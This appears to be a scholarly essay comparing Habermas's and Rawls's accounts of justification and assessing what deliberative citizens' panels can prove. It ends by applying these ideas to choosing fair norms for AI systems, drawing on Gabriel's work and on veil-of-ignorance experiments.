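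Habermas had presented the discourse principle as an account of what makes any norm of action valid. Rawls accepted it only as one acceptable way of arguing about politics, provided that its users arrive at a list of basic rights, give those rights priority and secure for everyone the means to use them. He responded similarly to Benhabib, who had argued that only a discourse model suits movements such as the women's movement. Rawls replied that her public sphere is what he calls the background culture, where the limits of public reason do not apply, so he found it hard to distinguish her view from a form of political liberalism.

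Habermas could answer that Rawls had renamed the problem without solving it. The criterion of reciprocity determines which conceptions belong to the family, so its authority cannot come from any one of them. Rawls wrote that people who reject constitutional democracy will also reject the criterion, and that within political liberalism nothing more need be said to them than that their doctrine is politically unreasonable. This explains how a citizen who already accepts the criterion should apply it, but not why it binds her.

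### Larmore on respect for persons

In *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, Larmore (1999) argued that neither man had answered this question. He thought their views were closer than Habermas had realized, because both wanted citizens to author their political principles and overlooked a principle that citizens do not author.

Larmore began by asking why political principles should need reasonable agreement when not all moral rules do. Many people believe, for example, that they may judge a cruel man by standards he would never accept. Larmore's answer was that states enforce political principles. Force is not wrong in itself, or there could be no states at all. But a government that relies on threats alone uses people's ability to respond to reasons merely as a means of controlling them. To respect them, it must be able to justify its principles to them as well as to itself.

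It follows that respect for persons binds citizens independently of their agreement. They look for agreement because they already accept respect: "it is what impels us to look for common ground at all". Respect also determines which agreement matters, since Larmore's test is what citizens would accept if they reasoned well and were committed to respecting one another equally. He acknowledged that this agreement is an idealization.

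He found Rawls unclear on this point. Rawls said that the parties in the original position would choose the liberal principle of legitimacy along with the principles of justice, as if both had the same source. But Rawls also built a commitment to fairness into the conditions of the choice, and the parties do not choose those conditions.

Habermas had claimed that the discourse principle (D) is the only thing given to citizens before they begin to govern themselves. Larmore asked where (D) gets its authority. Habermas sometimes appealed to the decline of religious and metaphysical worldviews to justify it. Larmore replied that people who give up religion as a basis for politics could just as well decide to maximize the general welfare. Modern dictators also claim to act for the people, so an appeal to the popular will does not lead to (D) either. (D) is controversial as a general claim about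 all norms. It is much more plausible if it covers only norms that a state enforces, but then it has the same content as Rawls's principle of legitimacy and rests on the same respect.

Habermas had already replied to an earlier version of this criticism in the postscript to *Between Facts and Norms*. He wrote that citizens first grant one another rights as equals, and only afterward turn these rights into protections against the state they have created, so no individual right exists before they associate. Larmore pointed to the words "as equals" and argued that people who already recognize each other as equals when they begin to grant rights did not acquire that recognition by granting them.

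This seems right. The same difficulty affected the derivation of Habermas's moral principle, where an equal right to speak did not yield an equal right to refuse. But Larmore's solution has its own difficulty. He admits that a person can reason well and in good faith without accepting the principle of respect, so the principle extends only as far as people happen to hold it. The state will then coerce some thoughtful dissenters on a ground they have no reason to share, which looks like the treatment that respect was supposed to rule out. Larmore accepts that liberalism, like any political doctrine, excludes somebody. He can add that no theory could make its first principle depend on agreement without already assuming that agreement matters.

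Gledhill resists this picture of Rawls for another reason. He thinks Rawls derived equality and respect from the political relationship between democratic citizens, rather than treating them as its foundation. This reading fits Rawls's method better, but it is less help to someone who asks why she should go on treating others as equal citizens when the practice no longer suits her.

Larmore argues that one norm, the principle of respect, does not depend on any agreement, real or hypothetical. His argument leaves open how to find out what respect demands. A landlord may sincerely want house rules that he could justify to every tenant and still not know that one of them works nights and sleeps during the hours set aside for repairs. If he takes the principle seriously, he has a reason to ask, because how it applies may well depend on what the tenants say.

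### Forst's Kantian Rawls

Many readers took the later Rawls to have given up justifying liberal principles to anyone outside a liberal culture. The American philosopher Richard Rorty approvingly described the new theory as simply "a historico-sociological description of the way we live now". If Rorty was right, Rawls rested his case on what people in a few modern democracies actually accept. Forst (2017), in *Political Liberalism: A Kantian View*, argued that this reading is the opposite of what Rawls meant.

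Forst's main evidence is that Rawls tolerated religious and philosophical doctrines only if they were reasonable, and did not take his standard of reasonableness from the doctrines themselves. To tell which doctrines were reasonable, Rawls needed a conception of justice with independent grounds. Forst finds those grounds in practical reason, above all in the idea that citizens must be able to justify basic institutions to one another as free and equal. Principles that meet this condition can be shared by reasonable persons, but "they are not called reasonable because many people actually share them."

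Forst uses an example from Rawls. Alexander Stephens, later vice president of the Confederacy, rejected Lincoln's appeal to natural right, arguing that the North should respect the South's shared political understandings about slavery. Rawls wrote that the reply to Stephens leads into political philosophy. A philosopher who only described shared understandings would have no reply, since white Southerners did share theirs. Forst adds that even if everyone had agreed that slavery should end, we would still need to know why that was right.

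He also finds a forerunner in Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant who wrote in defense of toleration in the 1680s, when Louis XIV was persecuting his church. Bayle has persecutors say, "I have truth on my side, therefore my violences are good works." Persecutors of every faith can make this argument with equal confidence, so it justifies none of them. Bayle asked his readers to set aside their interests and local customs and consider whether they would introduce persecution where it did not yet exist. He did not have to convene Catholics and Protestants to make the point, and a believer can accept it without doubting her religion. Hypothetical reasoning works well here because the argument depends on a symmetry between the parties that anyone can see, not on detailed knowledge of their lives.

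On Forst's reading, the overlapping consensus adds citizens' religious or philosophical reasons to the moral reasons they already share for accepting the political conception. He points to Rawls's requirement that believers continue to support the conception even if their own group comes to dominate society. Someone who supported it only because of her doctrine might well stop once her group had the votes. Forst compares justice to a diamond that shines in different colors under the light of different doctrines, though its worth does not depend on the light.

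This also answers Habermas's essay of 1996. If Forst is right, Rawls's citizens share a standpoint before any consensus exists, and their agreement is not luck. But Forst reaches this result by attributing to Rawls much of what Habermas had said he needed. Habermas thought Rawls was torn between the Kantian strategy of *A Theory of Justice* and a newer one that left moral validity to people's doctrines. Forst believes the Kantian strategy prevailed, although he concedes that Rawls obscured his own position by using "moral" both for the grounds of the political conception and for the contents of those doctrines.

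Some of Rawls's texts are hard to reconcile with Forst's reading. In his 1998 letter, Rawls denies that his view is Kant's or similar to it, though Forst can reply that he attributes to Rawls only a Kantian structure and not Kant's own ideas of practical reason. A more serious difficulty is Rawls's 1997 statement that a reasonable comprehensive doctrine must still confirm the political judgment "as true, or right". If the political conception already has all the authority it needs, it is unclear what remains to confirm. The last of Rawls's three kinds of justification raises the same problem, because it requires that a consensus exist. Forst explains very well why a consensus could not make a bad principle good, but less well why Rawls thought that the justification of a good principle was incomplete without one.

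### Whether the two theories compete

Some of the disagreement may arise because, as Gledhill notes, Rawls and Habermas meant different things by "justice". Rawls meant the principles by which a society's main institutions assign rights and distribute the benefits and burdens of cooperation. Habermas meant the validity of norms in general, which he saw as the counterpart of truth in statements of fact. He called justice "nothing material, no determinate 'value,' but a dimension of validity". He thought philosophers could defend equal rights from a universal standpoint, while questions of distribution belonged to politics and depended on circumstances.

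In Gledhill's view, each man then recast the other's theory in his own terms. Habermas criticized the original position as a defective version of the moral point of view and overlooked how closely Rawls had tied it to a particular kind of society and the relations among its citizens. Rawls replied as if Habermas had joined an American debate about whether fair procedures are enough. Gledhill thinks both inherited from Hegel the problem of showing that their principles are already implicit in what people do. Rawls looked to the institutions of constitutional democracy and hoped his theory would help bring about a better-ordered society, while Habermas looked to the practice of argument and claimed only to bring out the reason at work in it. Gledhill admits that he is emotionally drawn to Rawls, who makes the more powerful appeal to our moral sentiments, but he agrees intellectually with Habermas,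 who he thinks better understood what philosophy can do in a complex modern society.

Finlayson argues that Rawls's principles apply to institutions and that Habermas mistook them for a general theory of right conduct. This argument supports the same conclusion. If Finlayson is right, Rawls's political conception should be compared with Habermas's theory of law and democracy. Kędziora disagrees, because he thinks Rawls's principles function as moral norms.

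Rawls's own position in 1997 counts against a complete separation. He placed the discourse conception of legitimacy in the same family as justice as fairness, which he could hardly have done if the two dealt with different subjects. Both men explained when the state may rightly coerce its citizens, and both referred to what those citizens could accept. But they do not directly conflict on the distribution of wealth, because Habermas offered no competing principle. The separation also does little to settle what agreement is worth, because the question of whether a philosopher's judgment of what people could accept is good enough applies to rules for courts as much as to rules for friends.

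Besch comes closest to addressing that question. He finds in Rawls an "actualist" strand, which gives a say to real people who are reasonable as well as to the theory's idealized citizens. Rawls's appeal to the judgment of "you and I, here and now" supports this reading. It brings Rawls considerably closer to Habermas, and it explains better than Forst's reading why Rawls cared whether a consensus would ever form.

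The difficulty is that real people's objections count only if those people are reasonable. A citizen who rejects equal basic liberties altogether is unreasonable by Rawls's definition, so her refusal does not count against the theory. Another citizen may accept fair terms and equal liberties but deny that inequalities must benefit the least advantaged. His refusal does count, and it may persuade others that a rival liberal conception is better. Real citizens can therefore choose among the conceptions in Rawls's family, but they cannot reject them all. Habermas's participants likewise cannot reject equality in discourse, though he would have them defend even that requirement in argument with anyone who challenged it.

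Rawls died in 2002. Habermas looked back on the exchange in 2011, in his reply to the contributors to *Habermas and Rawls: Disputing the Political*, a volume that included Gledhill's essay. He admitted that he had understood Rawls's book only gradually, which is a reason not to treat every objection he made in 1995 as his settled opinion, or to suppose that the two men set out to defend opposite answers to a single question. Habermas died in March 2026.

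### The two theories compared

Habermas and Rawls still differ over how to treat a refusal by real people. Suppose a country's constitution forbids state schools to give religious instruction, and a religious minority rejects the clause. For Rawls, whether the refusal counts against the clause depends on the minority's reasons. If its members want the state to teach their creed as the truth to everyone's children, their refusal is no evidence against the clause. If they accept that other families have equal rights but object that the clause leaves poorer parents no affordable way to raise their children in the faith, they are reasonable citizens, so full agreement on the clause does not yet exist. Its defenders should then consider whether they have weighed the political values badly.

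Habermas would draw much the same distinction, but he would not let the defenders draw it alone. They would have to listen to the minority, respond to its reasons and be open to finding that their idea of a neutral school was less neutral than they had believed. If parliament had to decide before everyone was convinced, the minority would keep the right to reopen the question.

| | What is imagined | What must really happen | What a real refusal would show |
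|---|---|---|---|
| **Habermas** | A rational discourse in which everyone affected could agree, for the same reasons | People argue openly with those affected whom they can reach; for laws, citizens also need a fair democratic process that ends in a decision | That there may be an objection nobody has answered. If it stands up in argument, the norm is invalid; a refusal without good reasons leaves the norm's validity untouched |
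| **Rawls** | Parties who choose behind a veil of ignorance, and citizens who ask, as if they were legislators, what others could reasonably accept | Nothing, for the first argument from political values; for complete justification, all reasonable citizens must come to endorse the conception, each from his or her own doctrine | From a reasonable citizen, that public justification is incomplete and the conception may need revision. From someone who rejects fair terms, nothing about whether the conception is justified |

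## What a citizens' panel can prove: the debate up to 2020

Habermas and Rawls argued about what ordinary people could accept, but neither put his principles to a group of them and recorded the answers. In the 1990s political scientists began to do something similar with questions of public policy. Their best-known method is the deliberative poll, which the American political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988. Organizers gather a random sample of citizens, usually for a weekend, give them information and time to argue, and ask for their opinions before and after.

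In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) wanted to improve on both opinion polls and debate among politicians. An ordinary poll treats citizens equally, because everyone has the same chance of selection, but most respondents have barely thought about the question. Politicians have thought about it for longer, but much of their discussion is posturing or negotiation, because parties and voters hold them to their positions. Ordinary people in a discussion group have no seats to defend, so they can change their minds freely.

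### The Australian poll of 1999

In November 1999 Australians voted on whether to become a republic, with a president in place of the British monarch. Fishkin and his colleagues held a deliberative poll on the proposal beforehand.

In a poll of this kind, the organizers first draw a random sample and interview each person about the issue. Those who agree to take part receive a briefing document that sets out the main arguments on each side. An advisory board of people with a stake in the issue usually checks it for balance and accuracy. During the weekend, participants alternate between randomly assigned small groups and plenary sessions, where they question experts and policymakers who disagree with one another. Trained moderators encourage the shy, restrain the talkative and make sure every major argument is discussed. Finally, the participants answer the original questions again, confidentially.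 In many polls, researchers also question a separate sample that has not deliberated, to distinguish the effects of the discussion from those of the week's news.

In the Australian poll, support for the republic rose by 16 percentage points. Participants also learned about the proposal. The share who knew that the prime minister could dismiss the president at any time, but would later need the lower house's approval, rose from 16 to 73 percent.

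Other polls produced changes of similar size. In one held just before the 1997 British general election, the Conservatives and Labour each lost about 10 percent of the sample's votes, and the Liberal Democrats gained about 20 percent. But opinions changed little in a Danish poll on the euro in 2000, presumably because the Danes had already held six referendums on European questions and knew the subject well.

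These changes would count for little if the participants had simply followed the loudest speaker, but Fishkin and Luskin offered some evidence that they had not. The people who knew most at the end accounted for most of the net change, and education and social position hardly predicted who would change or in which direction. Only about half the small groups moved toward more extreme opinions, although studies of mock juries had suggested that most would. The researchers had only their own impressions and participants' questionnaire answers to judge whether confident, well-educated men dominated the discussions. These are weak evidence that the discussions met the condition Habermas cared about most, that only the strength of reasons should move people.

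The Danish researchers also questioned participants when they arrived for the weekend. In the preceding weeks, supporters and opponents of the euro had each learned mainly facts that favored their own side. During the weekend, each side learned more of the facts it had avoided. This is a single poll, but it fits the suspicion that discussion corrects a bias only when people talk with others who do not share it.

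### From the sample to the public

Suppose someone wants to use a panel's verdict to justify a policy to a whole country, or to justify a company's rule for an AI system to everyone who will live with it. He has to reason in three steps:

1. These people, once they were informed and had deliberated, agreed on X.
2. The whole public would agree on X under the same conditions.
3. X is therefore justified to the public.

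The first step is a report of something that happened, but "agreed" is often too strong a word for it. In a deliberative poll, participants only have to agree on which questions to ask the experts. They give their final opinions separately and privately, and the organizers count them. Deliberation may still produce agreement about what the dispute is. Suppose a town is choosing between a low, a medium and a high school budget. If some people rank high first, low second and medium last, it is possible for a majority to prefer low to medium, a majority to prefer medium to high, and a majority to prefer high to low. This cannot happen if everyone places the budgets on a line from low to high and ranks them by how close they are to their own favorite. Fishkin and Luskin reported that after deliberation more participants ranked their options along a single line in this way, at least on issues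 that had not yet received much attention.

Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, called the second step a "hypothetical claim" that the results are what the people would think under good conditions for thinking about the issue. Only the panel's members actually discussed the issue. For everyone else in the country, the poll supports a claim of hypothetical acceptability, which is the kind of claim Rawls made. The panel therefore serves Rawls's side of the argument as well as Habermas's.

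Fishkin and Luskin compared deliberative polling with the original position and proposed to replace thought experiments with real experiments. A philosopher who imagines a choice has to stipulate what the choosers are like, and small differences in the description can lead to very different principles. In a deliberative poll, the participants make the choice. They know who they are, so they resemble the "you and me" who examine Rawls's theory more than the parties behind the veil of ignorance.

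Another advantage of the poll over an imagined choice is that it can be repeated. Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people behind the veil would choose, and they could not settle the question by asking those people. Researchers who disagree about what an informed public would think of a pension reform can draw a second sample and see whether it reaches the same result. But even many matching results would not show what would happen if everyone deliberated at once, because parties, newspapers and lobbies would respond to a debate on that scale, and someone outside the samples might think of a new argument.

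Australians rejected the republic that November by about 55 percent to 45. Most voters had not spent a weekend studying the proposal with people who disagreed with them, so the result does not refute the second step. But it does mean that a poll can be right about what the public would think after such study and still be a poor guide to what it will accept.

The third step also assumes that a policy is justified to everyone if most people would support it after deliberating. In 2011 the Japanese government was considering replacing its state pension with individual private accounts. Fishkin reports that 69 percent of participants in a deliberative poll supported private accounts before deliberating and 29 percent did afterward. Support grew for raising the consumption tax to keep the existing system solvent. If the sample was representative, about three in ten Japanese would still have wanted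 private accounts after careful deliberation. Rawls and Habermas both asked what all reasonable or affected people could accept, and the support of a large majority does not show that everyone could accept a policy. Habermas did allow majorities to decide on statutes, provided the minority could reopen the question.

A questionnaire cannot show whether a dissenter likes to gamble or has noticed an unfair burden on younger workers. If nobody could answer the second dissenter's objection, the policy would fail Habermas's test no matter how many people supported it. So a panel may be more useful for finding objections than for counting supporters, which has little value without a good sample. A good objection counts against a policy even if the sample was badly drawn.

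### Lafont's objection

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), which she dedicated to Habermas, the philosopher Cristina Lafont argued against letting citizens' panels make decisions or send their verdicts straight to the government. She argued that this requires everyone outside the panel to defer blindly to the people in it.

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) defined deferring "blindly" as deferring with no reason to expect the decision to match the one you would have made yourself if you had the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin does this. Someone who knows nothing about pension finance can follow the advice of a union that shares her aims without deferring blindly, because she has a reason to expect the union to choose as she would. Lafont therefore did not object to delegation or to citizens who are too busy to study every issue.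 Her objection to panels was that their members disagree, and a citizen has no more reason to think that the majority shares her values than that the minority does.

Fishkin had written that a deliberative poll changes the opinions of its participants and leaves the rest of the population "largely untouched". Lafont quoted this and commented, "This is precisely the problem!" In terms of the three steps, Lafont could grant that the public as a whole would agree on X and still deny that any particular citizen knows whether he or she would agree.

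This part of the objection is too strong. Support for private pensions in the Japanese poll fell from 69 percent to 29, so at least 40 of every 69 supporters, or 58 percent, gave up the idea. A supporter who did not take part, and who knew of nothing unusual about herself, had reason to think that she would probably have given it up too. By Lafont's own definition, deference based on such a reason is not blind. She conceded a similar point to the philosopher Robert Goodin, whose example was a citizen who accepts majority rule because, under certain conditions, it gives her what she wants more often than any other rule. But people usually do know of something unusual about themselves. A wealthy investor who can afford a bad decade on the stock market, for example, cannot infer her own answer from the average.

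Lafont also had an argument that does not depend on these odds. Suppose a majority concludes that the law should allow gene editing of human embryos. Its members may think that editing is harmless, or that the benefits to many outweigh the risks to a few. These reasons conflict, and each commits a person to different further beliefs. A citizen who learns only the result cannot tell which of her other convictions she would have to give up, so she can obey the decision but cannot adopt it as her own view. The argument seems right, and it applies even if she is certain that she would have voted with the majority.

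It matters because laws are coercive. Lafont observed that researchers may ignore a view they have good reason to think mistaken, but citizens may not, because they force their decisions on people who have an equal right to make the law. Citizens owe one another reasons that address the views each actually holds, however mistaken those views may seem. Her argument is close to Larmore's about respect for persons, but she drew the more practical conclusion that a few hundred people cannot fulfill this duty by convincing one another.

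She proposed that panels stir public debate instead of replacing it. If a panel's considered opinion differs from the public majority's, a minority can use it to challenge the majority. She called this "a powerful tool" and valued panels for bringing in marginalized voices, in a passage of the book reproduced in Equality by Lot's *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024). She expected social movements to use panels' verdicts as they already use lawsuits, strikes and newspaper articles. Panels could also explain the main arguments to voters before a referendum, or examine new issues on which most people have no opinion yet.

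Lafont welcomed a scheme by Ronald van Crombrugge in which citizens would choose proposals, a panel would examine them, and those that survived would go to parliament. But she opposed giving panels a direct route to the state that leaves other citizens out. If a verdict only starts a debate, nobody has to accept the second and third steps of the inference on trust. A citizen who hears that most supporters of private pensions changed their minds can ask what changed them and judge the reason for herself.

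### Replies to Lafont

Fishkin answered that people outside a panel need not follow it blindly, because a well-run panel has reasons that others can identify. In Japan, he thought, participants turned against private accounts once they understood that each of them would bear the risk of a bad investment. People who were not on the panel can consider that reason too. This is a good reply, but it concedes much of what Lafont wanted, because the case for the panel's conclusion now rests more on the reason than on how many participants accepted it. The reply also depends on knowing why participants changed their minds. Fishkin called the reason obvious, but before-and-after percentages alone do not establish it.

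He then pointed out that a government has to make a decision, and that it can follow either ordinary polls, which record people's impressions of headlines, or the considered opinion of a similar sample. Most citizens took part in neither. He asked which vote should determine the verdict if a jury voted both before and after the trial. The comparison is a strong reason to prefer the deliberative poll to an ordinary one as evidence of what the public thinks best, but it does not show that the result is justified to those who would still reject it. A jury's verdict binds the defendant because the law gives juries that authority, and Lafont asked whether citizens should give panels similar authority.

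Fishkin also turned the objection against Lafont. In her book she had emphasized every citizen's right to challenge a law in court, but very few people ever bring such a case, and the rest have to live with the outcome. He added that most people live under a constitution written by people who died long ago. Lafont replied that a lawsuit matters for its effect on public debate. The losing side receives a reasoned judgment, which it can attack in the next case, and nobody has to accept a decision as legitimate merely because a majority favored it. A panel that published its reasons and left the question open could affect public debate in much the same way.

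Fishkin agreed that panels alone are a second-best solution. In 2004, he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman had proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay citizens to deliberate in local gatherings of about 500. He later suggested moving the discussions online to cut the cost. If nearly everyone took part, nobody would have to infer from a sample what the public would think after deliberating. If only some people came, they would not be a random sample, and Fishkin recognized that the hypothetical claim about what the public would think would then lose its basis.

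The political theorist Hélène Landemore went further than Fishkin, arguing in *Open Democracy* (2020) that assemblies chosen by lot could make laws and that their members are democratic representatives even though nobody elected them. On this view, a citizen outside the assembly is in roughly the position of someone whose preferred candidate lost an election. The citizen did not choose the assembly's members, but she had the same chance as anyone else of being selected.

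Lafont's reply to other defenders of panels applies here too. Voters choose representatives who they think share their aims, and a lottery gives them no such choice. She denied that being ordinary people qualifies panel members to speak for everyone, since ordinary people disagree. Nor would it be enough for citizens to authorize the assembly and keep the right to abolish it. People who authorized a dictator on those terms, she wrote, would not be living in a democracy. The comparison is harsh, because panel members are replaced by other citizens every few months and a dictator is not. But it shows that consenting to a procedure differs from having a reason to endorse its results.

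Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren defended a more modest kind of trust in 2012, proposing that citizens who have no opinion on an issue could follow a panel's recommendation when they vote in a referendum. A summary of the 2020 debate, also titled *Democracy without Shortcuts*, reports Warren's suggestion that many panels should work on different issues. People could then closely watch the panels on issues they care about and trust the others. Most people already treat newspapers and doctors this way, and voters would still make the decision.

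Lafont worried that such trust would make support for a referendum measure look stronger than it was. If 65 percent of voters would have supported a measure on its merits, and others who had never considered it raised the figure to 80, opponents would face what looked like overwhelming support. The danger is real, but votes cast out of habit or party loyalty create the same false impression.

A survey by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien suggests a better basis for trust. Respondents were more willing to accept the outcome of a citizens' assembly if they thought its members were like them, even after controlling for whether they liked the outcome. Lafont noticed that respondents wanted enough members who resembled them in the respect that mattered for the issue, rather than just any ordinary people, and also wanted members from the opposing camp. A panel on assisted dying could therefore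 report separately how its religious members, its doctors and its disabled members changed their minds. A religious citizen would learn more about what she might conclude from these separate reports than from the overall majority, and her deference would not be blind even in Lafont's sense.

### Habermas on deliberative experiments

Habermas welcomed the experiments but did not give panels the authority that Landemore wanted for them. *Political Communication in Media Society* (Habermas 2006) cites Fishkin's polls and an assembly in British Columbia, where 160 citizens met on six weekends to choose between three electoral systems. It also describes a study in which Michael Neblo asked people for their opinions on issues such as affirmative action, had them debate in groups and reach collective decisions five weeks later, and questioned them again after another five weeks. Their opinions moved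 in one direction instead of polarizing, and impersonal arguments mattered more than personal relationships.

Habermas took these studies as evidence that political deliberation can improve people's judgment. He had assumed this since the 1980s, and he called it an empirical question. But he thought small samples could give only "limited support" to a theory about how whole societies make their laws legitimate. In a large country, most political communication passes through mass media, where a few people speak and the rest cannot answer them. He asked whether this system as a whole could filter out bad arguments, even if not every part of it resembled a seminar. He thought it could only if the media were independent of money and the state and ordinary citizens could respond to what they heard. Even a successful weekend panel of a few hundred people does not test either condition.

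Habermas (2020) was more definite about the standing of a panel's verdict in *Commentary on, Cristina Lafont, Democracy Without Shortcuts*. He wrote that panels can act as political and educational pioneers because their opinions are better considered, but that "as samples they cannot replace the decisions of the population". In a democracy, he explained, the people who make the law are individuals whose yes or no must count equally. A random sample gives each of them an equal chance of being asked, but only those selected can answer. For everyone else, a panel is what Habermas had earlier called an advocatory discourse, in which participants speak for the absent. It is a much better one than a conversation between two philosophers, because its members lead many different kinds of lives and can correct one another about them.

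Habermas nevertheless disagreed with Lafont about why panels fall short. She had distinguished finding the right policy from justifying it to the people who must obey it, and he doubted that anyone can separate the two for norms. In his view, a norm is fully justified only when everyone shares the conviction that it serves all of them equally. This disagreement stemmed from a long-running dispute over whether agreement in discourse makes a norm right, as Habermas held, or indicates that it is right, as Lafont holds.

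The difference between actual discourse and hypothetical acceptance is smaller for a panel than it sounds. On either view, a few hundred people meeting for a weekend cannot make a norm right, but their verdict is evidence about whether it is. The strength of that evidence depends on which objections they heard and how well they answered them.

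## AI norms argued from hypothetical agreement, 2020 to 2026

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, treated the choice of norms for AI systems as the kind of problem Rawls had worked on. He argued that developers working on alignment, the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than look for the true moral theory and build it into their machines. In his view, every leading theory has implications that conflict sharply with most people's intuitions. Even someone who had found the true theory, he argued, could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so a powerful technology built on it would impose it on people with other reasonable views. Gabriel called the problem "political not metaphysical",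 echoing the title of Rawls's 1985 essay.

He also explained why developers cannot avoid the problem by having a system learn values from people's behavior. Somebody would still have to decide whose behavior the system should learn from. People also make choices that harm themselves, some want to harm others, and those who have had few opportunities may come to expect too little. Habermas had made a similar point in his 1995 exchange with Rawls, when he distinguished what people accept from what they have good reason to accept.

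### Three ways to find fair principles

One of three approaches Gabriel compared is to look for an overlapping consensus on principles for AI. Developers could follow the principles of justice in each country where a system operates, but some countries' principles are oppressive, some conflict with each other, and AI may be as hard to divide by country as the internet. Gabriel therefore considered human rights, which some people support because they hold life sacred and others because rights reduce harm. Rights against violence have wide support but give an assistant little guidance in most situations, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

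Gabriel also discussed a survey of 84 AI ethics documents, in which Jobin and colleagues had found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Interpretations of the shared principles also differed between documents. Gabriel concluded that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature.

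Even a more representative survey would not produce what Rawls meant by an overlapping consensus. A list of values common to 84 documents comes close to what he called "political in the wrong way", a conception assembled from what existing groups want. People may also agree only on the words. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that in a substantial part of the data where people compare a model's answers, the stated principles conflict or favor neither answer. For example, two groups may both want an assistant to be honest and kind but disagree about whether it should tell a proud beginner that his novel is bad.

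Another approach is to ask what principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Gabriel thought they would probably want AI systems to be safe and to avoid actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggested that they would want opportunities for human control and might require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people first. This last principle is as open to dispute as it was in 1971, when Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people behind the veil would choose.

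Habermas objected that the designer of a veil of ignorance cannot foresee what people will later learn. This is a serious problem for AI, because Rawls's parties know the general facts about society, and nobody yet knows the equivalent facts about future AI systems. Gabriel acknowledged that the parties would need a clear picture of the technology and that it was too early to have one. Someone designing the choice in 2020 might not have thought to ask whether an assistant should keep acting as a lonely person's only friend.

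The last approach is to combine people's actual views. Mathematical methods for doing this run into difficulties because people's preferences are often inconsistent and no rule for ranking options satisfies every reasonable condition. Gabriel was more hopeful about voting and public discussion. He wrote that democratic processes can show that people have actively endorsed principles, which makes the principles binding in a way that any justification they already have does not. He thought AI systems operating on a national or international scale might need such endorsement.

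Gabriel said developers could combine the three approaches, and warned them not to tie AI too closely to present-day morality, since people in the past had accepted serious injustices. Developers who first argue for principles and then seek endorsement follow the order of Rawls's 1995 reply. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) puts discussion earlier, proposing that the principles themselves come from a fair process of social deliberation and that people actively endorse them. Habermas had asked Rawls for much the same change in 1996.

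### Whether Rawls's test applies to a product

Gabriel noted that political philosophers had developed these approaches for the state, not AI. Rawls demanded wide agreement on political principles because people cannot easily leave their society and the state forces them to obey. Neither reason seems to apply to a chatbot, since a customer who dislikes how one company's assistant talks about religion can switch to another or do without. Rawls warned in 1971 that his principles might not suit the rules of private associations, and he let churches run themselves by values that outsiders reject. A company that obeys the law might therefore be free to choose its assistant's character, much as a newspaper chooses its editorial line.

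However, Rawls's readers disagree about which institutions belong to the basic structure. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that some include only institutions with the legal power to coerce, which leaves out private companies, while others include any institution that affects people deeply enough. Rawls started with the basic structure because it shapes what people can expect from life, and that reason favors the second view. Suppose three companies supply the assistants that most people in a country use to study, look for work and ask about their symptoms. A woman could refuse to use any of them, at some disadvantage to herself, but her employer or doctor might still use one to make decisions about her.

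Whether Rawls's test applies to an AI system seems to depend less on who owns the system than on what it does. If a government agency uses one to assess claims for benefits, the system's norms are part of how the state treats its citizens, so the test applies directly. A rule about how often an assistant jokes needs no such justification. The hard cases lie in between, such as a rule about answering questions on an election. Larmore argues that states need agreement because they use force, but the company forces nobody to believe the assistant's answers, so his argument gives little support to the test here. Still, if millions of people rely on the same few assistants, how those assistants describe the candidates may matter more than many laws.

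The question of ownership does not arise in Habermas's theory, because his discourse principle covers every norm of action, whether a parliament or a company issues it. But he left most disputed questions to democratic lawmaking. On his view, citizens should probably decide many contested rules for AI systems through legislation, even if a company reasoned about them flawlessly.

### The veil of ignorance as an experiment

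Rawls's parties are imaginary, but researchers can hide some facts from real people and ask them to choose. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, did this in five online studies, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). They recruited 2,508 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, and analyzed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

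Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. Some fields had more trees than others, so some members could expect much larger harvests. Participants had been told that a larger harvest would earn them more money. They chose one of two principles for the assistant. It could help the members with the poorest fields, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the richest fields. One set of participants chose before learning which field they would have, and a control group chose after learning it.

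The table compares the two groups by their odds of choosing to help the worst-off, meaning the share who chose this divided by the share who did not. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high behind the veil. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Study | People recruited | Setting | Odds behind the veil, relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the harvest | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
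| 2 | 890 | Same as study 1, with a larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Video game in which participants harvested trees themselves | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the other members were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | "Principle A" and "Principle B" in place of verbal descriptions | No significant difference |

The researchers then assigned participants new fields and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. They focused mainly on people who would now gain by switching. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept to this choice, compared with 30 percent in the control group. Of those who had chosen the largest total harvest behind the veil, only 29 percent kept to it.

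Most participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, which bears on the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. But Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what rational, self-interested parties would choose, and these participants do not seem to have reasoned that way. Many mentioned fairness when the researchers asked them to explain their choices. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness accounted for about 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for only 6.5 percent. The first figure may be inflated, because participants explained their choices afterward, and those who had helped the disadvantaged could easily cite fairness as the reason. Even so, the participants resembled citizens with a sense of justice more than Rawls's parties, which supports Habermas's doubt that purely self-interested representatives could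 stand in for such citizens.

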